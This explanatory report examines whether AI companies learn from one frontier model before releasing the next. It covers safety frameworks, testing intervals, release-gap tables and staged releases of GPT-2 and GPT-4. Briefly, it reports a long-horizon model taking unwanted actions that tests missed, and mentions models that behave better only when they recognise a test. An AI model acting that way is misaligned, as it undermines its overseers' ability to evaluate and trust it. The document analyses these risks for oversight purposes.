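# Do AI companies learn from one frontier model before releasing the next?

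## The idea that small steps give warning

Iterative deployment is the practice of releasing gradually stronger AI models so that developers and society can learn from each one. It matters most for frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and a handful of other companies build these models. In several statements since 2023, OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, has argued for the practice on the grounds that a weaker model exposes problems while they are still easy to fix, and so gives warning of what a stronger one might do. Evidence for or against this claim can come from what a company found in one model and what it did with the next.

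### How developers train, test and release a model

A developer makes a model in two broad stages. In pre-training, it trains a neural network on enormous amounts of text, adjusting the network a little at a time until it predicts the next words well. The developer then adapts the model for use. Much of this second stage is reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts many tasks, a scoring system grades the attempts, and training makes the better-scoring behaviour more likely. Some grades reward correct answers in mathematics or programming, and others reward good conduct. In *An Alien Mind* (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, describes graders, usually AI systems themselves, that check a model's actions against a written specification of how it should behave. He considers the method very effective in the average case but brittle, because it depends on how well the training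 covered the situations the model later meets.

No engineer writes out a model's finished behaviour in advance. Pachocki calls large training runs experiments, and says their results sometimes surprise the company and become harder to interpret as the systems grow more capable. Developers therefore have to find out what they have made by running evaluations, which are structured tests of what a model can do or how it tends to behave.

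*Frontier Capability Assessments*, from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes three common ways of assessing dangerous abilities. The quickest compares a new model's scores with those of an older model that the developer already considers safe. A more demanding assessment looks for one skill, such as laboratory technique, that experts think novices lack and would need to make a biological weapon. In the most realistic kind, some novices work through a simulated sequence of steps with the model's help and others without it, and the testers measure the difference. Developers usually report such results at release in a system card, which also describes the model's safeguards. Several developers have also published safety frameworks, including Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. These set capability thresholds, levels of dangerous ability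 at which the developers say they will add safeguards or stop.

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) treats release as a series of stages, with separate protections for research, internal deployment (use by the company's own staff and systems) and external deployment. The word "generation" is also ambiguous, because a company may pre-train a new model from scratch or put an existing one through more reinforcement learning, and give either a new number. A model can also change in important ways while keeping its name. The UK government's *Emerging Processes for Frontier AI Safety* (2023) suggested that developers reassess a model's risks after further training, or when it gains access to new tools. Here a generation means each new or substantially retrained flagship model, including point releases such as GPT-5.5 to GPT-5.6. This definition makes the steps look small and frequent, whereas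 the same history would look like a few large jumps if we counted only freshly pre-trained models.

### The case for learning by release

The fullest early statement of this idea is OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond*, from 2023. The company was trying to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), by which it meant AI systems generally smarter than humans. It hoped to minimise "one shot to get it right" scenarios by deploying weaker versions first and adapting as it went, in "a tight feedback loop of rapid learning and careful iteration". The essay discusses two kinds of learning without separating them. Governments and the public get time to see what the technology does and to regulate it, and the developer gets experience of operating it.

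OpenAI wrote in *Our approach to AI safety* (2023) that it could not do all its learning before release because "there is a limit to what we can learn in a lab". It said it could not predict all the good uses people would find or all the abuses, so it would widen access gradually and improve its safeguards as it learned. The UK government, which had no product to defend, similarly observed in a 2023 guide that the abilities and limits of frontier systems are often discovered only after millions of people have used them.

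Two years later, OpenAI tied the practice to a view of how AI progresses. *How we think about safety and alignment* (2025) said the company had once expected AGI to arrive in a single leap, so it had at first withheld GPT-2, an early text generator, as a rehearsal, treating a weak system with outsized caution. OpenAI now saw AGI as one point in a series of increasingly useful systems, and thought it could learn from each how to make the next one safe. In *Our principles* (2026), Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called the worry about GPT-2 misplaced but said it had led the company to iterative deployment. He also wrote that OpenAI did not intend iterative deployment to be its only safety strategy.

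The most concrete defence so far is OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026). Staff using a model built to work alone for long periods saw it take unwanted actions that the existing tests had missed. The company paused access, used the failures to develop new tests, train the model further and monitor it more closely, and then restored limited use. It concluded that "no fixed evaluation suite can anticipate every behavior." OpenAI is describing its own conduct, but the account is specific, and the steps came in the order we would expect if small steps give warning. However, the company applied the lessons to the same model, and carrying them over to a successor would be a further step.

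### What has to be true for it to work

The argument rests on several premises, and critics have disputed all of them.

The idea that small steps give warning assumes, first, that use reveals problems that tests miss. This seems well supported, but it is less clear what it justifies. In OpenAI's 2026 example, monitored use by a limited group inside the company revealed the failures without a public release. Some kinds of misuse probably appear only when outsiders use a model for their own purposes. Still, "we learn from use" is a weaker reason for offering a model to millions of people than it seems.

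Learning from small steps also requires that early mistakes do little harm. OpenAI wrote in 2023 of people working out what they want "while the stakes are relatively low", and for years the stakes were low largely because the models were weak. The 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* says that its models' own limitations had until then given the company confidence that they were safe to deploy in the areas it tracked, and that it expected this to change soon. Harmless releases from that period are therefore weak evidence about later ones. The Frontier Model Forum accepts that a deployment the developer can quickly modify is a good way to gather evidence, but says this mainly helps with risks that build up continuously, and much less with sudden, severe harm. A developer that has published a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained network) cannot take the model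 back.

A lesson from one model may not hold for a later one. In *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy*, the AI blogger Zvi Mowshowitz thinks OpenAI assumes far too much smoothness from one model to the next. He grants that AI will not go from useless to all-powerful overnight, but he worries about phase changes between models, when the old precautions stop working or no longer match the new threat. He expects these to coincide with jumps in how much damage a failure can do, since greater ability can cause both. OpenAI partly concedes this in its 2025 post, where it called insights from earlier models "useful but not definitive" for future ones. The quickest of the assessments described above also depends on lessons carrying over, because in it a new model is judged by its distance from an old one.

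Even lessons that carry over take time to learn. Scott Alexander, in *OpenAI's "Planning For AGI And Beyond"* (2023), argued that a company serious about gradual change would release one model, then wait until society had adapted and researchers had learned all they could before releasing another. OpenAI had instead launched ChatGPT in late November 2022, helped Microsoft launch its Bing chatbot in February, and planned to announce GPT-4 within months. The best replies Alexander could find were that a careful company might hurry now to build a lead, then use that lead for safety research later, when models are dangerous enough to make the research more valuable, or that early effort might use up the easy improvements, so that later progress has to wait for new computing hardware, which is slow to build and hard to hide. OpenAI had made a version of the second argument in a footnote that appears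 in the Alignment Forum's copy of its essay. Alexander was unpersuaded, because rivals had matched OpenAI's supposed leads within months and the safety researchers he spoke to said they were already fully occupied with existing models.

Finally, a warning helps only if someone acts on it. Mowshowitz supports releasing models step by step for now, but thinks this works only if a company uses it in part to decide when to stop. According to Fortune (2025), Miles Brundage, formerly OpenAI's head of policy research, thought the 2025 post tipped the company towards release unless there was incontrovertible evidence of immediate danger. Commercial pressure also pushes companies towards release, and OpenAI acknowledged in 2023 that companies might cut corners to get ahead.

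AI companies sometimes act on a warning, but they also loosen the rules that would oblige them to. In August 2026, OpenAI delayed a model because of early signs of dangerous hacking ability. Anthropic had rolled back in February its promise to pause training if its models became more capable than it could control, as Axios reported in *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026).

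### Four questions for any case

A company can notice a fault, announce it and fix it for current users without the next model being any different. Four questions help to tell these outcomes apart:

1. Did anyone find the problem?
2. Did they find it in time, meaning before it did harm, or at least while the company could still alter the next model?
3. Did the finding change a decision about the next model, such as when to release it, to whom, or with what safeguards?
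4. Did it change how the company trained the next model?

Outsiders can often answer the first two from dated documents, but the other two are harder. Companies make these decisions in meetings, and the public sees only a release date and perhaps a stated reason. A model may come out late because of a safety finding, a shortage of computing power or a marketing plan, and a decision to carry on unchanged may leave no trace. The best evidence is a company naming the finding, the date and what it stopped. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) comes close, because the company tied a two-week pause in reinforcement learning to a specific security incident and a specific test result.

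Changes in training are harder still to trace, because developers change many things at once between generations, such as the data, the amount of computing, the reward system and the safety training. In 2023 OpenAI reported that GPT-4 was 82% less likely than GPT-3.5 to respond to requests for disallowed content, but the figure alone does not show which change produced the improvement. In the same post, OpenAI said GPT-4 was 40% more likely to produce factual content and credited answers that ChatGPT users had flagged as wrong. This is a plausible way for the use of one model to inform the training of the next, but OpenAI did not report how GPT-4 would have done without the flagged answers. More recently, Pachocki writes that GPT-6 Astra is significantly better aligned than GPT-5.6 Sol, meaning that it more reliably tries to do the right thing, and he credits "important advancements" that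 he does not name. These might have grown out of faults in Sol, or equally out of research that was under way long before Sol existed.

The clearest way to settle such a question is to train two models that are identical except for the change and compare them. This is very expensive for a frontier model, though a developer could do it at a smaller scale. Evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, is a further complication, because a model that behaves better only when it recognises a test will get the same results as one that has improved.

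### Does the warning come early enough?

Whether a finding comes in time is partly arithmetic. Warning time is the time between the first detectable sign of a danger and the danger itself. Response time is what the company needs to confirm a finding, decide, and change its safeguards or its training. Between the two come the test itself and the wait for a model to test. In the worst case the first sign becomes detectable just after the company has tested a model, so nobody can see it until the next one is ready. The warning is then usable only if

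warning time > gap between tested models + testing time + response time.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that the first sign of a dangerous hacking ability is detectable six months before the ability itself arrives. The company tests a new model every two months, testing takes one month, and adding safeguards takes two more. If the sign becomes detectable on 1 January, just after a test, the next model is ready for testing on 1 March, the results arrive on 1 April and the new safeguards are in place on 1 June. That is a month before the dangerous ability arrives on 1 July.

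If progress were twice as fast, models would cross the same gap in ability between the first sign and the danger in half the time, so the warning would shrink to three months. If nothing else changed, the danger would arrive on 1 April, the day the test results come in and two months before the safeguards are ready.

| Scenario (months) | Warning | Gap | Testing | Response | Time to spare |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
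| Original pace | 6 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Progress twice as fast | 3 | 2 | 1 | 2 | −2 |
| Twice as fast, models tested twice as often | 3 | 1 | 1 | 2 | −1 |
| Twice as fast, no gap at all | 3 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 0 |

Smaller and more frequent steps shorten only the gap. In the fast case, even removing the gap would leave the company just enough time, because testing and response already take all three months. To do better, the company has to test faster, respond faster or raise the alarm sooner. The UK government's guide suggested raising the alarm sooner by setting a deliberately low "buffer" threshold, which triggers action well before the dangerous level. That helps, but faster progress also shortens the warning a buffer gives. To get five months of warning at double speed, the company needs a sign that would have come ten months ahead at the old speed. It should expect more false alarms the further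 ahead it looks.

According to the Frontier Model Forum, most assessments take between a few days and a couple of weeks, or longer if they find something worrying. Responding to the findings can take much longer. OpenAI spent over six months on safety work between finishing GPT-4's training and releasing it. In August 2026, its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold after the two-week pause had ended. The gaps between models are on record, and their length has varied.

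The formula also assumes that the test catches the sign, the company believes the result, and the response works. It covers only one company's models, although a rival may build a dangerous model first. It also counts danger only from public release, although staff may already be using the model internally while tests are still running.

The calculation's largest omission is the sudden jump. It works only if an ability grows gradually enough to be detected before it is dangerous. If a single training run takes a model from no detectable sign to a dangerous level, the warning time is zero. Faster testing or response would not help then, and only safeguards already in place would. The Frontier Model Forum says developers that move in small, planned increments typically meet fewer surprises of this kind, which favours iterative deployment but does not mean they meet none. There is also little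 or no warning when an ability grows gradually but nobody is looking for it. In a November 2026 essay that David Manheim quotes in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but...* (2026), Pachocki wrote that he expected further transformative abilities from coming models, but that he did not know what they would be and "we may not be testing for them today".

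## How often companies promised to test, and how often models came out

A company's release schedule largely determines the gap between tested models, one of the three delays a warning has to outlast. Between September 2023 and May 2024, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each published a numerical limit on how far a model could advance before the next round of tests. All three have since dropped those numbers, and OpenAI and Anthropic now release flagship models about twice as often as they did before August 2025.

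### Promises to test at set intervals

Anthropic (2023) made the first of these promises in version 1.0 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, which took effect on 19 September 2023. The company would test for dangerous abilities every three months and each time a model's "effective compute" had grown fourfold, even in the middle of a training run. Effective compute counts better methods as extra computing power, so a developer that doubles both its computing power and the efficiency of its methods raises effective compute fourfold. The three-month rule was meant to catch gains from fine-tuning (further training of an existing model) and from better tools.

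Anthropic also aimed for a sixfold buffer, so that a model would trigger the alarm when its effective compute still had to grow about sixfold for it to become dangerous. If a model narrowly avoided triggering the alarm at one test, its effective compute would have grown fourfold by the next and would still have to grow by a factor of 1.5 for the model to become dangerous, so training could continue during testing. In its 2024 policy, Anthropic estimated that the effective compute of leading models grew very roughly 35-fold a year between 2018 and early 2024. At that pace, a fourfold increase takes a little under five months, and the remaining 1.5-fold increase takes about six weeks.

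Scheduling tests by effective compute helps them keep up with progress. If effective compute grows twice as fast, the next test comes in half the time, whereas a three-month interval doesn't change. In 2023, Anthropic expected that more dangerous models might need more frequent tests, perhaps at every doubling of effective compute.

The next version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024) kept the fourfold trigger but lengthened the interval from three months to six. Anthropic would first check whether a model was "notably more capable" than the last one fully assessed, which meant either a fourfold rise in effective compute or six months of accumulated fine-tuning and similar improvements. If neither applied, no further testing was required, though the executive in charge of the policy could order some. A full assessment, including the final decision, should ideally take about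 a month.

Anthropic said the three-month schedule had forced its teams to put frequent testing ahead of thorough testing and better methods. Its online change log (Anthropic, 2026) also lists where the company fell short in the policy's first year. The latest round of tests finished three days late. Some tests left out basic techniques for drawing out a model's full ability, and those in one area were not designed to establish the sixfold buffer. Anthropic judged that none of this had posed more than minimal risk. The buffer matters much more than the three-day delay, which hardly matters, because the buffer made it safe to wait between tests. Anthropic dropped the sixfold requirement in version 2.0, saying that the science of evaluation could not yet support so precise a figure, and replaced it with informal forecasts of how a model would score in the next round.

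OpenAI (2023) published a trial version of its *Preparedness Framework* on 18 December 2023, with a tighter testing interval. The company promised to evaluate all its frontier models, "including at every 2x effective compute increase during training runs" (quoted in Mowshowitz, *On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework*). At Anthropic's rough rate of growth, a doubling takes about ten weeks. The second version, from April 2025, has no such multiple and ties testing mainly to deployment. It covers new frontier models that OpenAI plans to release, as well as some internal systems and some updates to existing models.

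OpenAI wrote in *Updating our Preparedness Framework* that advances in reasoning let it improve models more often, "sometimes without major new training runs". This is a fair objection to the old rule, which could miss a large gain in ability that took little extra computing power. OpenAI responded with a growing set of automated evaluations that it could run more often. *OpenAI says it may adjust its safety requirements if a rival lab releases high-risk AI* (2025), a news report from that month, describes a clause that lets the company relax its safeguards in response to a competitor. OpenAI said it would first confirm that the risks had changed and publicly acknowledge the adjustment.

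Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* also dropped its specific testing intervals. The first version, from May 2024, aimed to test models after every sixfold increase in effective compute and every three months of fine-tuning progress. The second, from February 2025, kept the idea of an early warning but said only that the company intended to test its most powerful models regularly.

Anthropic dropped its own numbers in February 2026, when it rewrote its policy as version 3.0. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version in force since July, requires a "risk report" every three to six months. These reports assess the dangers of all the company's public models together, along with any internal models that pose significantly greater risks. Unlike system cards, they do not accompany each release. Anthropic must publish an analysis sooner when it releases a model significantly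 more capable than any whose risks it has already analysed in public, and within 30 days of deciding that a model in internal use poses significantly greater risks of certain kinds. In each risk report, Anthropic must also review its decisions since the previous report to use such models internally, and state whether those decisions still seem reasonable.

| Policy | Date | Interval |
|---|---|---|
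| Anthropic, version 1.0 | September 2023 | Test at every 4x effective compute and every 3 months |
| OpenAI, trial version | December 2023 | Test at every 2x effective compute |
| Google DeepMind, first version | May 2024 | Test at every 6x effective compute and every 3 months of fine-tuning |
| Anthropic, version 2.0 | October 2024 | Full assessment after 4x effective compute or 6 months of improvements |
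| Google DeepMind, second version | February 2025 | Test "regularly" |
| OpenAI, second version | April 2025 | Test before covered deployments |
| Anthropic, version 3.4 | July 2026 | Risk report every 3–6 months |

The Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research institute, gave the Anthropic rewrite a mixed review in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. GovAI thought it was better for a company to be honest about its constraints than to retain commitments it would not follow. It valued the transparency of the new reports but noted that they still rely largely on the company's own account. It also worried that competitors would use the rewrite as an excuse to weaken their own commitments.

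None of this proves that the companies test less than they used to. If a company releases a flagship model every eight weeks and tests each one first, it tests more often than the three-month rule required. But a rule tied to release requires no testing between releases, so a model can gain a great deal of ability in training, or be used inside the company, before any test is due. The old compute intervals applied during training, when a company can still easily change the model.

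### What the law requires between one model and the next

Two sets of legal duties now apply alongside these promises. The European Union's AI Act regulates general-purpose models that could cause harm on a large scale, and a Code of Practice published in July 2025 gives developers a recognised way to comply. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all signed it. Signatories carry out a full risk assessment before they put a model on the market. Between full assessments, they run lighter tests at "trigger points" of their choosing, which can be based on elapsed time, training compute or stage of development, for example. If a company deliberately changes a model enough to undermine its earlier case that the risks were acceptable, it must finish a new assessment before putting the changed version on the market. Signatories also send the EU's AI Office an updated report on their most capable models at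 least every six months, with some exceptions.

When a model is "similarly safe or safer" than one already assessed, the Code lets the company do without the outside evaluators otherwise required for the risk in question and skip the six-monthly update. To qualify, the company must have no reason to expect the model to cause the harm in new ways. The model must also score no higher than the older one on relevant lightweight benchmarks, apart from negligible differences, and must not differ in design, abilities or safeguards in any way that could be expected to raise the risk. A company can therefore use what it learned from one model in place of a test of another, but only if the second is no more capable in the areas that matter, so a smaller, cheaper version of a flagship could qualify but a clearly stronger successor should not.

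California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), in force since January 2026, requires developers to publish a report when they deploy a new frontier model or a "substantially modified" version of an existing one. Large developers must include summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments and say how far outside evaluators took part. The law does not specify how much modification is substantial. Large developers explain in their published frameworks how they decide, so they have plenty of room for judgement about point releases. They must also send the state's emergency services office a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models, every three months or on another reasonable schedule that they propose.

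OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* describes how the company applies both laws. OpenAI runs automated evaluations on covered models before deployment. If these suggest that a model may have reached a higher level of danger, OpenAI also considers evidence that takes longer to gather, such as attempts by human experts to provoke dangerous behaviour. The company may reassess a model at any point, drawing among other things on "insights from other deployed models". It treats the results of a single round of testing as a minimum estimate of what a model can do, since users may later find ways to get more out of it. The framework describes the stages at which OpenAI assesses a model but sets no maximum time or amount of training between tests.

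These laws therefore constrain companies mostly at the moment of release. They make it harder to release a stronger model without any assessment, but neither requires a company to wait until it has learned what it can from its previous model.

### How often flagship models came out

The table below lists the flagship models of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google from GPT-4 onwards, with the number of days since the same company's previous flagship in brackets. Most of the dates come from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress. Where Epoch gives the date of a particular version, or the date programmers got access, the table uses the announcement date instead. It leaves out small and cheap models, the more powerful "Pro" versions of OpenAI's models, and models that only selected organisations could use. From 2024 onwards, the Google models listed are those in its Pro line.

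| OpenAI | Anthropic | Google |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, 14 Mar 2023 | Claude, 14 Mar 2023 | PaLM 2, 10 May 2023 |
| GPT-4 Turbo, 6 Nov 2023 (237) | Claude 2, 11 Jul 2023 (119) | Gemini 1.0, 6 Dec 2023 (210) |
| GPT-4o, 13 May 2024 (189) | Claude 2.1, 21 Nov 2023 (133) | Gemini 1.5 Pro, 15 Feb 2024 (71) |
| o1-preview, 12 Sep 2024 (122) | Claude 3 Opus, 4 Mar 2024 (104) | Gemini 2.0 Pro, 5 Feb 2025 (356) |
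| o1, 5 Dec 2024 (84) | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 20 Jun 2024 (108) | Gemini 2.5 Pro, 25 Mar 2025 (48) |
| GPT-4.5, 27 Feb 2025 (84) | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, new version, 22 Oct 2024 (124) | Gemini 3 Pro, 18 Nov 2025 (238) |
| o3, 16 Apr 2025 (48) | Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 24 Feb 2025 (125) | Gemini 3.1 Pro, 19 Feb 2026 (93) |
| GPT-5, 7 Aug 2025 (113) | Claude Opus 4, 22 May 2025 (87) | |
| GPT-5.1, 12 Nov 2025 (97) | Claude Opus 4.1, 5 Aug 2025 (75) | |
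| GPT-5.2, 11 Dec 2025 (29) | Claude Sonnet 4.5, 29 Sep 2025 (55) | |
| GPT-5.3-Codex, 5 Feb 2026 (56) | Claude Opus 4.5, 24 Nov 2025 (56) | |
| GPT-5.4, 5 Mar 2026 (28) | Claude Opus 4.6, 5 Feb 2026 (73) | |
| GPT-5.5, 23 Apr 2026 (49) | Claude Opus 4.7, 16 Apr 2026 (70) | |
| GPT-5.6, 9 Jul 2026 (77) | Claude Opus 4.8, 28 May 2026 (42) | |
| GPT-6 Astra, 3 Sep 2026 (56) | Claude Fable 5, 9 Jun 2026 (12) | |
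| | Claude Opus 5, 24 Jul 2026 (45) | |

The table ends in early September 2026. By the end of November, OpenAI had released GPT-6.2 Astra, Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5.2, and Google had released Gemini 4. GPT-6.2 Astra came out at least 59 days after GPT-6 Astra.

The median gap between OpenAI's model releases fell from 113 days for the seven gaps from GPT-4 to GPT-5 to 56 days for the seven from GPT-5 to GPT-6 Astra. The average of the later seven is also 56 days. Anthropic's median fell similarly, from about 114 days up to Claude Opus 4.1, which came out two days before GPT-5, to 55 days from then until Claude Opus 5. Google shows no such trend. Its gaps range from 48 to 356 days, and it released no new Pro model between 19 February and mid-August 2026.

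These medians depend on what counts as a flagship. GPT-5.3-Codex was a programming model, and without it OpenAI's median since GPT-5 rises from 56 days to about 67. Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Fable 5 came out 12 days apart but belong to different product lines, so that gap is a poor measure of how long Anthropic took to get from one model to its successor. Counting Google's flagships by name also misses some improvements. Its cheaper Gemini 3.7 Flash, from August 2026, scored higher on Epoch's index of general ability than Gemini 3.1 Pro, and the September 2024 version of Gemini 1.5 Pro scored more than five points higher on that index than the May version with the same name.

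Counting releases across the whole industry makes the speed-up look much larger. In *The Release Clock*, the commentator Segreto (2026) counted 67 releases from seven companies and found that the average gap between releases fell from 38 days in 2023 to 29, then 14, and then 8 in the first half of 2026. He attributes this largely to more companies joining the race. If three companies each release a model every 56 days, evenly spaced, a new model comes out about every 19 days, but each company still has 56 days to learn from its own. Segreto's averages for single companies in 2026 are 35 days for OpenAI and 29 for Anthropic, shorter than the table's because he counts more models as flagships. His count also has errors. He wrote that Meta had released no frontier language model since April 2025, but Epoch lists Meta's Muse Spark in April 2026.

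A stricter count includes only models that set a new record on Epoch's index, whichever company made them. Thirteen reasoning models (models trained to work through a problem before answering) did so between September 2024 and June 2026, an average of one every 53 days. Most of the releases in the broad count therefore did not set a record. GPT-4 held the top position for about a year, but Epoch AI found that no later model had led for much more than three months.

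Segreto also gives a reason to doubt that the gaps will keep halving. Part of the recent drop came from companies switching from one big annual launch to point releases, and they can make that switch only once.

### How much ability each step added

Frequent releases give more warning only if the steps between them are small. Epoch's index combines many benchmarks into one scale. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, scores 130 on it, and GPT-5 scores 150. Epoch estimates that the best score has risen by 14 points a year since reasoning models arrived in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning training. At 14 points a year, the best score would rise about two points in a 56-day gap between releases, but the steps between OpenAI's models were uneven.

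| Model | Days since previous flagship | Index score | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | | 150.0 | |
| GPT-5.1 | 97 | 149.6 | −0.4 |
| GPT-5.2 | 29 | 153.3 | +3.7 |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 56 | 156.2 | +2.9 |
| GPT-5.4 | 28 | 156.5 | +0.3 |
| GPT-5.5 | 49 | 158.7 | +2.2 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 77 | 161.1 | +2.4 |

The longest wait between releases brought no measurable gain, and the largest gain came after only 29 days. Single steps are hard to measure because each score is uncertain by around two points or more either way, which is about as large as most of the changes. Totals over several steps are more reliable. OpenAI gained 24 points in the seven steps from GPT-4 to GPT-5, or 3.4 a step, and 11 points in six later steps, or 1.8 a step. Anthropic's steps also shrank, from about 3.6 points each between Claude 2 and Claude Opus 4.1 to about 2.5 since. These smaller steps are some support for iterative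 deployment. Both companies have also been improving faster overall, with OpenAI's rate rising from about 10 points a year to 12 and Anthropic's from about 12 to nearly 18.

Two steps in the earlier period were much larger than its average. GPT-4o scored 128.8 in May 2024. Four months later, OpenAI's next flagship, o1-preview, scored seven points higher. It was the company's first reasoning model, and o1 gained another seven points within three months. The older trend of 6 points a year would have added about two points in the first four months. This is close to the sudden jump that the warning calculation cannot handle. It came from a new way OpenAI had found to train models, and the spacing of the company's releases did not prevent it.

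General ability is also only a rough guide to how dangerous a model is. A two-point increase might include a large improvement at hacking or none, and a company could not tell which from an average over many benchmarks.

### Time to test

Companies have to fit pre-release testing into the end of each gap between releases, once the new model is nearly finished. The Frontier Model Forum's usual range for testing, a few days to a couple of weeks, would fit easily into a 56-day gap. The month that Anthropic's 2024 policy allowed for a full assessment and decision would take up more than half of those 56 days, and all of the 28 days between GPT-5.3-Codex and GPT-5.4. The EU Code gives 20 working days, or four weeks, as an example of adequate time for evaluating most of the risks it covers.

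In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had given some testers less than a week for safety checks on a coming major model. The newspaper's sources also said that the company now ran many safety tests on earlier versions of a model than the one it released. If so, the results might not hold even for the released model. The article included OpenAI's statement that its automated evaluations could "keep up with" a faster release schedule. Both accounts may be true, since automated tests can run overnight but people looking for new problems need more time.

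The model was o3, which came out on 16 April, 48 days after GPT-4.5. That gap alone did not force the company to limit testing to a week. But companies spend much of the time between releases on training, and one that is eager to launch will be most tempted to save time at the end, when the model works and only the checks remain.

Companies also need time to act on what testing finds. Suppose that testing takes 30 days and that changing the safeguards or training takes another 60. The 60 days is an invented figure, but it is well below the more than six months that OpenAI spent on safety work before releasing GPT-4. The lesson from one model would then be ready 90 days after its testing began. Before GPT-5, OpenAI had a new flagship ready for testing every 113 days, so the lesson would have been ready 23 days before the next model was. With flagships 56 days apart, the next model would be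 ready for testing 34 days before the lesson was, and the first to benefit would be the model after that, unless the company held the next one back.

Shorter gaps do help the company find a problem sooner. If a sign of danger becomes detectable just after a test, the company completes its response 146 days later with gaps of 56 days, and 203 days later with gaps of 113 days. But at the faster pace, another model will have been ready to release without the fix by then.

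How much this matters depends on the kind of fix. A company can add a filter that blocks dangerous requests, or restrict who may use a model, at almost any time before release. A change to training has to come early enough to affect the next model. By the time a flagship model is on sale, the company may have been training its successor for weeks or months, so a fault that only users discover is more likely to change the training of a later model than that of the next one.

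## Staged releases: GPT-2, GPT-4 and Claude Mythos

A company that releases models too quickly to learn from one before the next can still slow down within a single release. In a staged release, the company gives one model to a small group first and to more people later. OpenAI did this with GPT-2 in 2019 and, less openly, with GPT-4 in 2022 and 2023. Anthropic did it with Claude Mythos Preview in 2026.

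A release stage is a test if the company has said beforehand what result would make it continue or stop. If the company continues whatever it finds, the stage is only a delay, which gives other people time to prepare but doesn't require the company to learn anything.

### GPT-2, February to November 2019

By February 2019, OpenAI had trained GPT-2 in four sizes, from 124 million to about 1.5 billion parameters. The company feared that people would use the larger versions to write fake news, impersonate others by email or automate abuse on social media, so it published only the smallest.

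| From | Who had access | How long | What OpenAI and its partners measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2019 | Anyone, to the 124-million version | 3 months | Talk of misuse on public forums |
| May 2019 | Anyone, to the 355-million version | 3 months | How convincing readers found the text, and how well software could detect it |
| August 2019 | Anyone, to the 774-million version; four research partners, to the full model | Under 3 months | The same, and how easily extremists could adapt the model |
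| November 2019 | Anyone, to the full model | | |

*Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019), OpenAI's final report on the process, presents the February release as the first step of a staged release, in which findings from smaller models informed decisions about larger ones. According to MIT Technology Review, however, OpenAI at first simply withheld the full model and switched to a "staged release" only in May. If so, OpenAI designed the process after the first stage had begun.

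Cornell University researchers asked people to rate the credibility of GPT-2's text out of 10. The 355-million-parameter version scored 6.07, the 774-million version 6.72 and the full model 6.91. Each step roughly doubled the model's size, but the second added much less credibility than the first. OpenAI said this smaller gain made it more inclined to release the full model.

Other results were less reassuring. Researchers at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies showed that extremists could fine-tune GPT-2 to produce propaganda for four ideologies, including white supremacy and jihadist Islamism. OpenAI's own detector recognised about 95% of the full model's text, but OpenAI had written in August that a usable detector would probably need to be 99.9% to 99.99% accurate. For example, if a model wrote 1,000 of 100,000 articles, a detector that errs 5% of the time on both kinds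 would catch 950 of the machine-written articles and wrongly flag 4,950 of the 99,000 written by humans.

OpenAI also monitored public forums, where it found people discussing misuse but saw no sign that they were building anything. The discussion had declined by mid-May. Solaiman and colleagues attribute the discussion to media attention after GPT-2's announcement. They also acknowledge that monitoring forums would not reveal what governments or sophisticated criminals were doing.

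OpenAI came closest to stating a condition in August, when it said that a partner's findings, or malicious use of the 774-million version, could change its plan to release the full model. It did not say how bad the findings would have to be. Neither the Middlebury result nor the weak detector stopped the release. OpenAI wrote that the early credibility research had made it "generally more cautious about releasing language models" in the same post that announced the next release.

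By then, there was little point in withholding GPT-2. OpenAI had spoken to more than five groups that had replicated it, and the chipmaker NVIDIA had trained a model more than five times as large. Larger models were public by November, so in the last stage OpenAI was mostly testing the release procedure. OpenAI said it had kept to its original plan in order to give other developers a test case of a full staged release.

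Some AI researchers had called the original decision a publicity stunt, while others thought it a smart precaution. Altman's later verdict on the worry suggests that the critics were right about the immediate danger. But the first delay is still defensible, because OpenAI could not know in February how soon others would catch up, and practising caution on a weak model had little downside. These reasons are a poor defence of the last delay.

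OpenAI had trained all four sizes of GPT-2 before it published any, so nothing it learned from a small one could change how it trained a larger one. The lessons could affect only the next model, GPT-3. In June 2020, OpenAI offered GPT-3 to approved users through an API (a connection that lets outside programs use a model on the company's computers) and did not release the weights. It argued that this made it easier to respond to misuse. This was a real change in how OpenAI released a model, although the API also let it charge for use. However, Solaiman and colleagues had described a public API for producing text at scale as a substantial threat, because it would let unskilled people use the technology. GPT-3 was also more than a hundred times as large as GPT-2, so OpenAI could infer very little about it from GPT-2's reassuring credibility scores.

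### GPT-4, August 2022 to March 2023

OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 and announced it seven months later. Members of the public were using a version of it well before the announcement, mostly without knowing it.

| From | Who had access | How long | What OpenAI or Microsoft measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2022 | OpenAI staff and, over time, more than 50 outside experts | About 6 months | Harmful answers, help with weapons and hacking, ability to act alone |
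| Late 2022 | Some Bing users in India, in small tests | Unclear | Unclear |
| 7 February 2023 | Bing users admitted from a waiting list | 35 days | User ratings and the length of conversations |
| 14 March 2023 | ChatGPT subscribers, and programmers from a waiting list | | |

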